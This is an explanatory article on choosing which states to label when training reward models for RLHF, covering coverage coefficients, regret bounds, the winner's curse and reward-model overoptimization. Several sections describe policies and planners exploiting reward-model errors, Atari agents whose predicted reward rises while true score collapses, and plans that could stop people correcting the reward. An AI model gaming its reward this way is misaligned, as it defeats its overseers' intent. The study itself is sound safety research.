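# Choosing which states to label when training a reward model for reinforcement learning

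## What is a reward model, and which states are involved?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. For many tasks, such as driving well or answering a question helpfully, nobody can write the reward as a formula, although most people recognise good performance when they see it. Developers therefore collect people's judgements of examples, train a neural network called a reward model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the main method for adapting the language models behind chatbots before release. People can judge only a small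 share of the situations a program may get into, so somebody has to choose which ones to show them. A poor choice can leave the reward model wrong in the situations the trained program ends up in.

### A car that labellers have seen only on the road

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) includes experiments on Car Racing, a video game in which a car, viewed from above, drives on a track with grass on both sides. The *state* is the situation the car is in, which in this paper is a 64-by-64-pixel image. The *action* is three numbers, for steering, gas and brake. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states the car passed through and actions it took.

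Each step of a trajectory earns a reward, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards. Most work discounts the sum: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The aim of reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest possible expected return,

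$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

In the experiments of Reddy and colleagues, a simulated labeller classed each step as good if the car drove onto a new patch of road, neutral if it was on a patch it had already covered, and unsafe if it was off the road. Suppose instead that every example came from careful drivers who never touched the grass. The labeller would have used "good" and "neutral" many times but never "unsafe". The reward model would still output a number for an image of the car on the grass, since a neural network outputs a number for any image of the right size, but that number would not be based on any label for a car off the road. It might be low, but it might also be high if fresh grass shares the features that distinguished fresh road in the labelled images.

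### From judgements to a number

The most direct kind of label is a score. TAMER, an early system, had people score an agent's actions one after another and fitted a reward model to the scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the forerunners of the modern method. However, people are not well calibrated when they give scores. One labeller may give a 6 where another would give an 8, and Casper and colleagues note that even the order of the examples biases the scores.

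Class labels are easier to give. Reddy and colleagues turned them into rewards by fixing a number $R_c$ for each class and weighting it by the probability that a classifier assigns to the class:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c,$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. If good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −5, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted reward is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The weakness lies in the menu. A driver who pulls onto the verge to let an ambulance pass has done something that none of the three classes describes, and whichever one the labeller picks will teach the model something false.

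The commonest method today asks people to compare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To get from choices to rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. Here the strength of a clip is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the two sums:

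$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

If the current reward model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap in points between two players. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice. Here it is 0.13 if the labeller picked A and 2.13 if the labeller picked B, so a surprising answer moves the network much more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and stops any prediction from rising above 0.95.

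Comparisons are also incomplete, because they don't record how strongly a labeller prefers one option to the other. Casper and colleagues give a small example of how this can mislead. Labellers always see that action A is worth 1. They recognise action B as worth 10 only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise overlook its merits and value it at 0. They therefore prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons, although B is worth more on average.

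More importantly for the choice of states, the formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every step of two equally long clips does not change the probability. Comparisons between stretches of road can therefore rank driving on the road from better to worse, but they do not show how grass ranks relative to road. For that, somebody has to compare a clip with grass in it to one without.

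### Where a policy spends its time

Whether a wrong reward for grass does any harm depends on how often the car is on the grass. The *visitation distribution* of a policy captures this: how often the policy is in each state and takes each action there. The usual discounted version, in the form given by *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021), is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

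and multiplying it by the policy's probability of each action gives the version for pairs of state and action. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the whole thing add up to 1. Early visits count for more than late ones. If a policy keeps the car on the road for 100 steps and then leaves it for good, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the grass gets a weight of $0.99^{100} = 0.366$ and the road gets 0.634. A plain count over a run of 1,000 steps would have put the grass at 90 per cent.

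*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the expected return is an average over this distribution. With the scaling above, it is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Suppose the true reward is +1 for each step on the road and −1 for each step on the grass. The average reward is then 0.634 − 0.366 = 0.268, and dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.01$ gives a return of 26.8. A reward model that also gives +1 for grass would put the same policy's return at 100. For a policy that never leaves the road, the return is 100 under both the true reward and the reward model, so the error has no effect.

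### Three distributions over states

Training with a reward model involves three distributions, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from running them together.

The labeller sees states or trajectories drawn from the *labelling distribution*, which in the driving case consists of clips from careful drivers.

*Behaviour data* are the trajectories the policy learns from, whoever produced them. They may train the policy, a value function (an estimate of the future return from a given state), or a model of the environment that predicts what the car will do next. None of these uses requires a person to judge the trajectories. For example, a network trained on a large log of learner drivers, who spin off the track fairly often, can predict how the car handles on grass.

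Then there is the visitation distribution of the policy that optimisation finally produces. Imagine that the reward model scores untouched grass like untouched road. The policy with the highest predicted return may then follow the track as far as the first bend, go straight on, and stay on the grass, where there is always another patch the car has not covered. With invented figures, and with the final policy leaving the road at step 100 as before, the shares are:

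| Distribution | Road | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clips (careful drivers) | 100% | 0% |
| Behaviour data (learner drivers) | 70% | 30% |
| Final policy | 63% | 37% |

The log of learner drivers helps the car get across the grass but doesn't correct the reward for being there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Behaviour data helps only with the how, so a developer can have plenty of it about a region and still have no information about whether anyone wants the car there. That information has to come from labels, so the reward model is affected by the mismatch between the first and last rows. The standard measure of this mismatch is the coverage coefficient, which is infinite in this example. It is the largest ratio, over all states, of a state's probability under the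 policy to its probability under the labelling distribution.

Nobody can know the last row in advance, because the final policy depends on the reward model, which depends on labels that someone had to choose before that policy existed. The gap between the rows also has a systematic cause. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate on states away from its training data, and that the policy will learn to visit those states.

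In real experiments the distributions can be close together or far apart. Christiano and colleagues kept them close by cutting the labellers' clips from the policy's own trajectories and updating the reward model with the answers while the policy trained. They asked for feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, but the labelled clips changed as the policy did. Reddy and colleagues deliberately separated the distributions. They trained a model of the environment on random driving, used it to synthesise trajectories for the labeller, and then deployed an agent that planned its route using the learned reward. For comparison, they also drew queries from real runs in the game, some by a random policy and some by one that maximised the current reward model. Those queries rarely reached unsafe states, and the resulting reward models could not reliably distinguish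 good, neutral and unsafe states. The example of the careful drivers is therefore plausible, since a labelled set can miss the dangerous states without anybody meaning to leave them out.

### On-policy and off-policy

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the policy that gathers the data the *behaviour policy*. In *on-policy* learning, each version of a policy learns from trajectories that it has just produced. In *off-policy* learning, the trajectories may come from elsewhere, usually from a store of everything that earlier versions did, to which the current version keeps adding. In *offline* learning, the data set is fixed and was collected by another, possibly unknown policy, and the new policy does not act in the environment until training is over. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that "batch"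 learning sometimes means offline learning and sometimes a procedure that still gathers fresh data between rounds.

All of these terms describe the behaviour data. People who write about reward models also use "off-policy" to describe states that the policy has not visited, as when they ask whether a reward model is accurate off-policy. A car that learns strictly on-policy, from only its own latest laps, can still depend on a reward model whose labels all came from other drivers.

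### The same words for a language model

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written since, including any text that a search engine or other tool has returned. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the policy is the language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. A partial response is a state partway along a trajectory, and the full response completes the trajectory. Lambert describes a coarser view, common in practice, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends there. The reward model then gives one score to the finished response, usually with no discounting. Process reward models are an exception, since they score the separate steps of a chain of reasoning. Under the coarser view, the policy influences only its responses and not which prompts arrive. In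 a long conversation or a task with many tool calls, it also influences the later prompts.

The same three distributions exist for language models. Labellers typically compare responses sampled from the model before reinforcement learning. The behaviour data are the responses the model writes during training, and the final policy is the model at the end, whose responses may be quite unlike the ones people compared. The prompts can also differ between reward-model training and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods were reused for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the first stage and 31,000 for the second, and according to Lambert the paper does not document whether any prompts were used in both. Lambert also notes that "on-policy" is used more loosely in this field to include responses from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, such as the one just before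 preference training began. By the stricter definition, those responses are off-policy once the first update has changed the model.

### A reward model for states nobody has visited

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that machine-learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on, yet a reward model should be accurate "*off-policy*, on states the agent has never visited". A change in the inputs can also make the policy perform badly, but they considered the problem more serious for the reward model, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still sound. They did not claim to know of a principled solution.

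They gave two reasons for wanting such accuracy. The first is to draw the agent towards good trajectories that it has not tried. A car that has only driven forwards may need to reverse out of a dead end. If the reward model scores reversing badly because no labelled clip contained any, training will steer the policy away from a manoeuvre that people would have approved. The second is to keep the agent from bad trajectories before it tries them. Feedback on what an agent has already done comes too late for this. That hardly matters in a video game, where the car goes back to the start line, but on a real road, a labeller who sees only clips of what the car has done can mark a crash as unsafe only after it has happened.

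## Why does low error on labelled states not protect the policy?

Developers usually test a reward model on labelled states held out from training. If those states come from the labelling distribution, the test measures the average error over that distribution. But the harm to the policy depends on the average error over the states that policies visit, which can be very different.

### The regret bound

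Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy that comes out of training on the reward model. *Regret* is the true return lost by using $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$. Write $J$ for a policy's true return and $\hat J$ for the return that the reward model predicts for it. Adding and subtracting the predicted returns gives

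$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the reward model undervalues the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the policy obtained. The middle bracket is zero or negative if training has succeeded, since $\hat\pi$ then has the highest predicted return of all policies. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. A return is the average reward over the visitation distribution divided by $1-\gamma$, so

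$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\hat r - r]\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}|\hat r - r| + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}|\hat r - r|\Big).$$

The labelling distribution does not appear anywhere in this bound.

We can check the bound on the car that leaves the road at step 100. Its reward model gave +1 for grass where the true reward was −1, an error of 2, and the car spent 36.6 per cent of its discounted time on grass. The mean error under the car's own visitation distribution is therefore 0.732. The best policy never leaves the road, where the model is right, so the mean error under that policy's distribution is 0. With $1-\gamma = 0.01$, the bound on regret is 73.2, which equals the difference between the true returns of 100 for the best policy and 26.8 for the car.

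The reward model must be accurate on the states visited by both the best policy and the policy that training selects, because training can lose return by overestimating bad states or underestimating good ones. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 per step but the reward model predicts 0.4, while another policy earns 0.5 and the model predicts its rewards correctly. Training selects the second policy, which earns 0.4 less per step than the best one. A developer who then checked the reward model only on the states that policy visits would find no error.

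Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) prove a similar theorem in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They measure the distance between two reward functions over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions, after removing differences that never affect which policy is best. Their bound on regret is this distance multiplied by a factor that includes $K/(1-\gamma)$. $K$ must be large enough that, for every transition, $K$ times its probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability at any time step under *either* optimal policy, the one for the true reward or the one for the learned reward. A uniform distribution always meets this condition, but $K$ can then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 squares and four moves. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise covering plausible transitions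 broadly and leaving out unlikely or impossible ones.

These bounds limit how large regret can be, but not how small. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so even the worst reward model causes no regret. The size of a regret also means little without a scale. *STARC* (2023) criticises Gleave and colleagues' bound on this ground, arguing that people want to know how much reward they might lose relative to the total they could have had. Losing 10 is serious if the best and worst policies are 12 apart, but trivial if they are 10,000 apart.

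### From labelled states to visited states

To bring the labels in, call the labelling distribution $\mu$ and rewrite the error under a policy as a weighted average over the labelled states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}|\hat r - r| = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\mu(s)}\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)| \;\le\; C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}|\hat r - r|, \qquad C(\pi) = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

This step is a *change of measure*, and $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient. Regret is then at most $\big(C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)\big)/(1-\gamma)$ times the mean error on labelled states.

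Suppose a policy can go to any state and stay there. One state has 0.1 per cent of the labelling probability and a true reward of 0, but the reward model predicts 1. The model is right about every other state, and the highest reward among those is 0.8. The mean error on labelled states is only 0.001, so the reward model looks very accurate. But the policy with the highest predicted return stays in the mispredicted state. Its coverage coefficient is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the reward model's mean error under this policy is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per step. The policy earns 0 instead of 0.8, so its regret is 0.8 per step, or a discounted total of 80 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

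A held-out test would probably miss this. The chance that a test set of 500 states drawn from the labelling distribution does not include the bad state is $0.999^{500}$, or 61 per cent.

The same mean error would have been reassuring if more of the labels had been on the bad state. The table shows the largest possible error on that state when the mean is 0.001.

| Share of labels on the bad state | Coverage coefficient of a policy that stays there | Largest error there |
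|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0 | infinite | no limit |

The policy will choose the bad state over the state worth 0.8 only if the bad state's predicted reward exceeds 0.8. With a mean error of 0.001, that is possible only if the bad state has less than 0.125 per cent of the labels. If the developer had raised that share to 1 per cent, they could have used the same test score to rule out this failure.

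However, the coefficient describes a worst case. A policy may spend all its time in a state that labellers rarely saw and still do well, because the reward model happens to be right about that state. If the reward model's errors were unrelated to which states the policy visits, a coefficient of 1,000 would usually be far too pessimistic.

### Selection for overestimates

Low error on labelled states does not protect the policy, because the policy chooses states by their predicted rewards. A prediction is the true reward plus an error, so a search for the highest prediction favours states where the error is large and positive. If 100 states are all truly worth 0.5, and their prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will be about 0.75. With 10,000 such states it will be about 0.89, because the search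 has more errors to choose from, even though the errors are no larger on average.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study it outside reinforcement learning from human feedback, in work that fits a model to past decisions and uses it to pick better ones. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, where the goal is for more refugees to find jobs, and set up the simulation so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The usual method, which scores the new rule with a fitted model, still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates of the gains in the real problem ranged from 22 to 75 per cent.

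Bastani and colleagues show that scoring the policy with a second model, trained on separate data, removes the part of the bias that comes from random noise, because the second model has different noise. Any systematic error that both models share remains. The same should hold for reward models, so a second one trained on new labels from the same careful drivers could be just as inaccurate on grass.

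Regularisation can cause a reward model to overestimate the reward of bad states that have few labels. It is a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise by discouraging extreme predictions, and it pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce. If driving on grass is worth −5 and has few labels, for example, a prediction pulled towards 0 is an overestimate.

### A planner that searches for errors

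An agent that plans might find the reward model's overestimates by searching, which is worse than drifting into one. Suppose it has a good model of the world, can work out what the reward model would output for outcomes that nobody has yet produced, and carries out whichever plan scores highest. It then searches every outcome it can foresee, however far from the labelled states. The highest-scoring outcome may not be what the labellers wanted, just as researchers who adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score for "dog" do not get a picture of a dog. Fresh labels would not prevent the first such failure if labellers judge only what the agent has done, because they would see the plan only after the agent had carried it out.

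The argument depends on the agent aiming at the reward model's output. Reddy and colleagues' agent did so by design, because it planned its route using the learned reward. It is much less clear that a language model does. Training uses the reward model's scores to adjust the language model's weights, and the finished model can run without any reward model. It may have acquired habits that earned high scores without any tendency to look for new ways of earning them. This makes the problem narrower but doesn't remove it, because a car that was rewarded in training for driving on grass may later seek out grass with great skill, even if it never consults a reward model again. Any error that a planner can foresee a way to reach matters, whereas the errors that matter for a policy shaped by past rewards are those it encountered in training and whatever it generalised from them.

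The argument also assumes that the policy can reach the states where the reward model is wrong. Among all possible images there is very likely one that the reward model scores above any good lap, but a racing car can only produce camera views of track and grass. An agent that can browse the web and run code can bring about many more outcomes. The argument also assumes that the first failure does serious damage. If each decision does little damage and labellers can correct the reward model before many more follow, the total loss stays small. This no longer holds if a single plan can do lasting harm or stop people from making the correction.

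The argument is therefore strong for systems that search over plans using a learned reward, but conjectural for policies that were only shaped by reinforcement learning. The middle bracket of the regret bound reflects this difference. If an optimiser falls short of the highest predicted return, the bound grows by the shortfall, but the optimiser may never find the bad state. A stronger optimiser may find it with the same reward model, so good behaviour under weak optimisation is poor evidence that the reward model is sound.

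### Coverage for language models

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, apply these ideas to language models, treating a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. The labelled responses come from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. *Global coverage* holds if, for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

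$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

"Every policy" includes, for each possible response, a policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of about $10^{-470}$ or less. The condition can still hold, but only if $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{470}$, which makes the resulting bound useless.

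*Coverage within a KL ball* asks for less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a policy from the reference is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The ratio now has to stay below a constant $C_\varepsilon$ only for policies whose divergence, averaged over prompts, is at most $\varepsilon$.

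Song and colleagues warn that a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the average logarithm of the ratio still allows a ratio as large as $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x))$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 and the policy gives a certain response half the time, this is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Half of the policy's output could then be a response that the reference policy would write about once in a billion attempts, and that labellers would almost certainly never have judged. In their summarisation experiments, which trained models of two sizes with two preference methods, the average divergence ended higher than 10, between 27 and 69. At 27 the geometric mean of the ratio is about 500 billion, although for a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum length, this is a factor of only about 1.7 per token.

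Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, need global coverage. Without it, a policy can fit the labelled responses well and still do arbitrarily badly on the full objective. Online methods train a reward model and then sample from the current policy under a KL penalty. They need coverage only within a KL ball, as long as the reward model's outputs are bounded.

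### What counts as an error when labels are comparisons

Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so, as Song and colleagues note, they can at best produce a reward model that is correct up to a constant for each prompt. A model that overrates every response to a prompt by 5 has a mean absolute error of 5 on that prompt but causes no regret. In the signed form of the bound, the constant lowers the term for the best policy and raises the term for the obtained policy by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The model needs to accurately predict the difference in reward between a response from the best policy and a response from the obtained policy.

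The constants can do harm when the policy's actions affect which states come next. Suppose labellers compared road clips only with road clips and grass clips only with grass clips. A reward model could predict every comparison correctly and still add 3 to the reward of all grass. Grass worth −1 would then score 2, above road at 1, and the car would head for it. Gleave and colleagues show that multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. So does adding a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state, because these terms cancel along a trajectory and leave only a term that depends on the starting state. Any other added term changes the set of best policies for some reward and some environment. Coverage therefore depends on which states are compared with each other, as well as on which states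 appear in the comparisons.

### Missing labels and models that are too simple

A reward model can be wrong about a state because labellers never judged anything like it. It can also be wrong after they have judged thousands of similar states, if the model is too simple to fit those states and all the others at once. The two errors look the same in the model's outputs but need different fixes.

The coverage coefficient can greatly overstate the harm from missing labels because it treats every state as unrelated to the rest. An example from Song and colleagues has three responses described by two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Labellers see only the first two. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the second response's reward is halfway between the other two, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 for the first two imply 0.8 for the third. This prediction is correct even though the third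 response has an infinite coverage coefficient. However, an error of 0.1 on the second response becomes an error of 0.2 on the third. If the labelled responses had all had the features (1, 0), the labels would not have determined the weight of the other feature. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) concludes more generally that if the best policy uses a direction in feature space that a fixed pool of trajectories does not cover, no way of choosing labels from that pool can recover it.

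A worked example by Bastani and colleagues isolates the other fault, a model that cannot represent the true values. The true value of an option $t$ between 0 and 1 rises in a straight line from 0 to its peak, then falls steeply back to 0 at $t = 1$. The model is a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over the whole range. With the peak at $t = 0.99$ and a value of 1 there, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of 0.0033. The line is highest at $t = 1$, where it predicts 0.995 but the true value is 0. One per cent of the unlimited data lies beyond the peak, but a straight line through the origin cannot fit both the rise and the fall.

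The best fit of such a model depends on where the labels lie. With all the labels beyond the peak, the best slope drops to about 0.50. The line then predicts 0.25 at $t = 0.5$, where the true value is 0.505, so the error has moved to another region. The choice does not improve either, because any line with a positive slope is highest at $t = 1$, so only a more flexible model would help.

*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states that if the model class contains the truth, the best fit is the same under the training and test distributions, and ordinary training approaches it as data accumulate. Otherwise the two best fits may differ, and importance weighting was designed for this case. It also matters how far the model class is from the truth, and at which inputs. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to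 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that some model in the class is close to the truth at *every* input, which guarantees that a good model exists for both distributions. If the class is known to fit well only on average over the training data, a shift to other inputs unavoidably amplifies the misfit. The straight line, for example, has a tiny average error but an error of nearly 1 at the point that gets chosen.

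Large neural networks can represent very complicated rewards, so missing labels are probably a more common fault in them than a model that is too simple. A developer can tell which fault is present by adding labels in the suspect region and training again. If the error falls there, labels were missing if it also stays low elsewhere, and the model is too simple if it rises elsewhere. Pessimistic methods, which lower reward estimates where the data leave them uncertain, still have to account for a model that is too simple. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that one such method needs a useful upper bound, in advance, on how badly the model class fits, and that a worst-case bound may be too crude to be useful.

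### Collecting preferences near the policy's distribution

A model that cannot be accurate everywhere should at least be accurate where the policy goes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give this idea a formal place in a theory of language-model training. They bound the gap between a policy's measured score and its true value by three terms, one of which comes from *reward shift*: the reward model learned from the responses of earlier policies, while training optimises the responses of the current one. That term is at most

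$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\times\;\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},$$

where $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the current policy, $D_{\text{train}}$ is the labelling distribution and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on it. The first factor is another coverage coefficient. It takes the root mean square of the probability ratio over the labelled data, where the earlier coefficient took the maximum. For the state with 0.1 per cent of the labels, the first factor is $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 31.6, and the second is $\sqrt{0.001}$, or 0.0316. Their product is 1, the same error per step as before.

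Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a part for prompts and a part for responses, whose product bounds the coefficient. If programming questions make up 1 per cent of the labelled prompts but 25 per cent of the prompts in use, the prompt part is about 2.6, even if the policy's responses have not changed. A developer could reduce it by labelling more programming questions, whereas correcting for a drift in the responses requires new samples from the current policy.

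The theory suggests that collecting more relevant preference labels can reduce the training error, and that collecting labels nearer to the policy's distribution can reduce the coefficient that multiplies it. Tang and colleagues do not derive a rule for dividing a budget between these two measures, and they expect them to matter most once the number of prompts and sampled responses is no longer the main source of error. The theory also requires that the policy never produce anything that had zero probability under the labelling distribution, so it does not cover the example of the careful drivers and the grass. Because it compares the measured and true value of the same policy, it concerns only the overestimates in the regret bound. Labels gathered around the current policy can correct those overestimates and still leave a better policy undervalued.

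## What happens when the reward model is fixed, and how is it noticed?

The coverage coefficient describes a worst case, so only experiments can show how much reward a policy usually loses. Experimenters usually gather labels up to some point, freeze the reward model and continue optimising the policy. They also need a trusted measure of true performance. In video games, they can use the game score. For language models, researchers mostly use a *gold reward*, a reward function that stands in for people. It supplies the labels for training the reward model and later scores the policy.

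### Frozen reward models in games

Christiano and colleagues normally spread their comparisons over the whole of training. To test whether this mattered, they also ran an offline version in which all the comparisons came from the beginning, when the policy still acted more or less at random. A simulated labeller answered according to the true reward, so human error played no part. The two versions used similar numbers of comparisons, with 700 each on the simulated robots and, on the Atari games, 5,500 for the normal version and 5,000 for the offline one.

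The offline version did poorly. On Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the states the agent visits change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. A random Pong player loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips presumably taught the reward model much more about losing than about winning.

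A fixed reward model can fail with a new agent even if its labels were collected throughout an earlier agent's training and that agent scored well. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games. They froze the reward model from their best run, which had used 6,800 comparisons spread over training, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed.

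Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted and true reward in Montezuma's Revenge, using the play of an agent trained together with its reward model. The two agreed well, provided the labels came from the simulated labeller. The same kind of reward model then failed with a new agent, probably because the labelled clips followed the first agent's route through the game and the new agent found other routes.

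Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when labelling had stopped. While labelling continued, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy. But once the bad behaviour was common enough to appear in the clips, labellers could mark it down.

### Gold reward and distance from the starting policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how this failure develops in language models. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out 10 per cent, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with no further labels, either by reinforcement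 learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses from the unchanged starting policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

They measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence follows from $n$ alone. It is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

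$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

$\alpha$ controls the initial rise and $\beta$ the later fall, and their values differ between methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The best place to stop is where the gold reward peaks, which is found by setting its derivative to zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reward returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, and falls to zero when the divergence is 16. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times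 the divergence at the peak. With both methods, the proxy score keeps rising even after the gold reward's gain is gone.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. A KL penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done, but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

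Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then carries, on average, a fixed share of a point of gold reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, the gold reward should rise by 0.8 for each unit the proxy rises. It would lag behind the proxy, as the winner's curse predicts, but never fall. Since it did fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the policy leaving the proxy's training distribution. They infer this from the shape of the curve, which noise with a different distribution could also bend. For example, they suggest that if longer answers were always better among the labelled responses,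 the proxy may reward length itself, even in answers so long that further length adds nothing.

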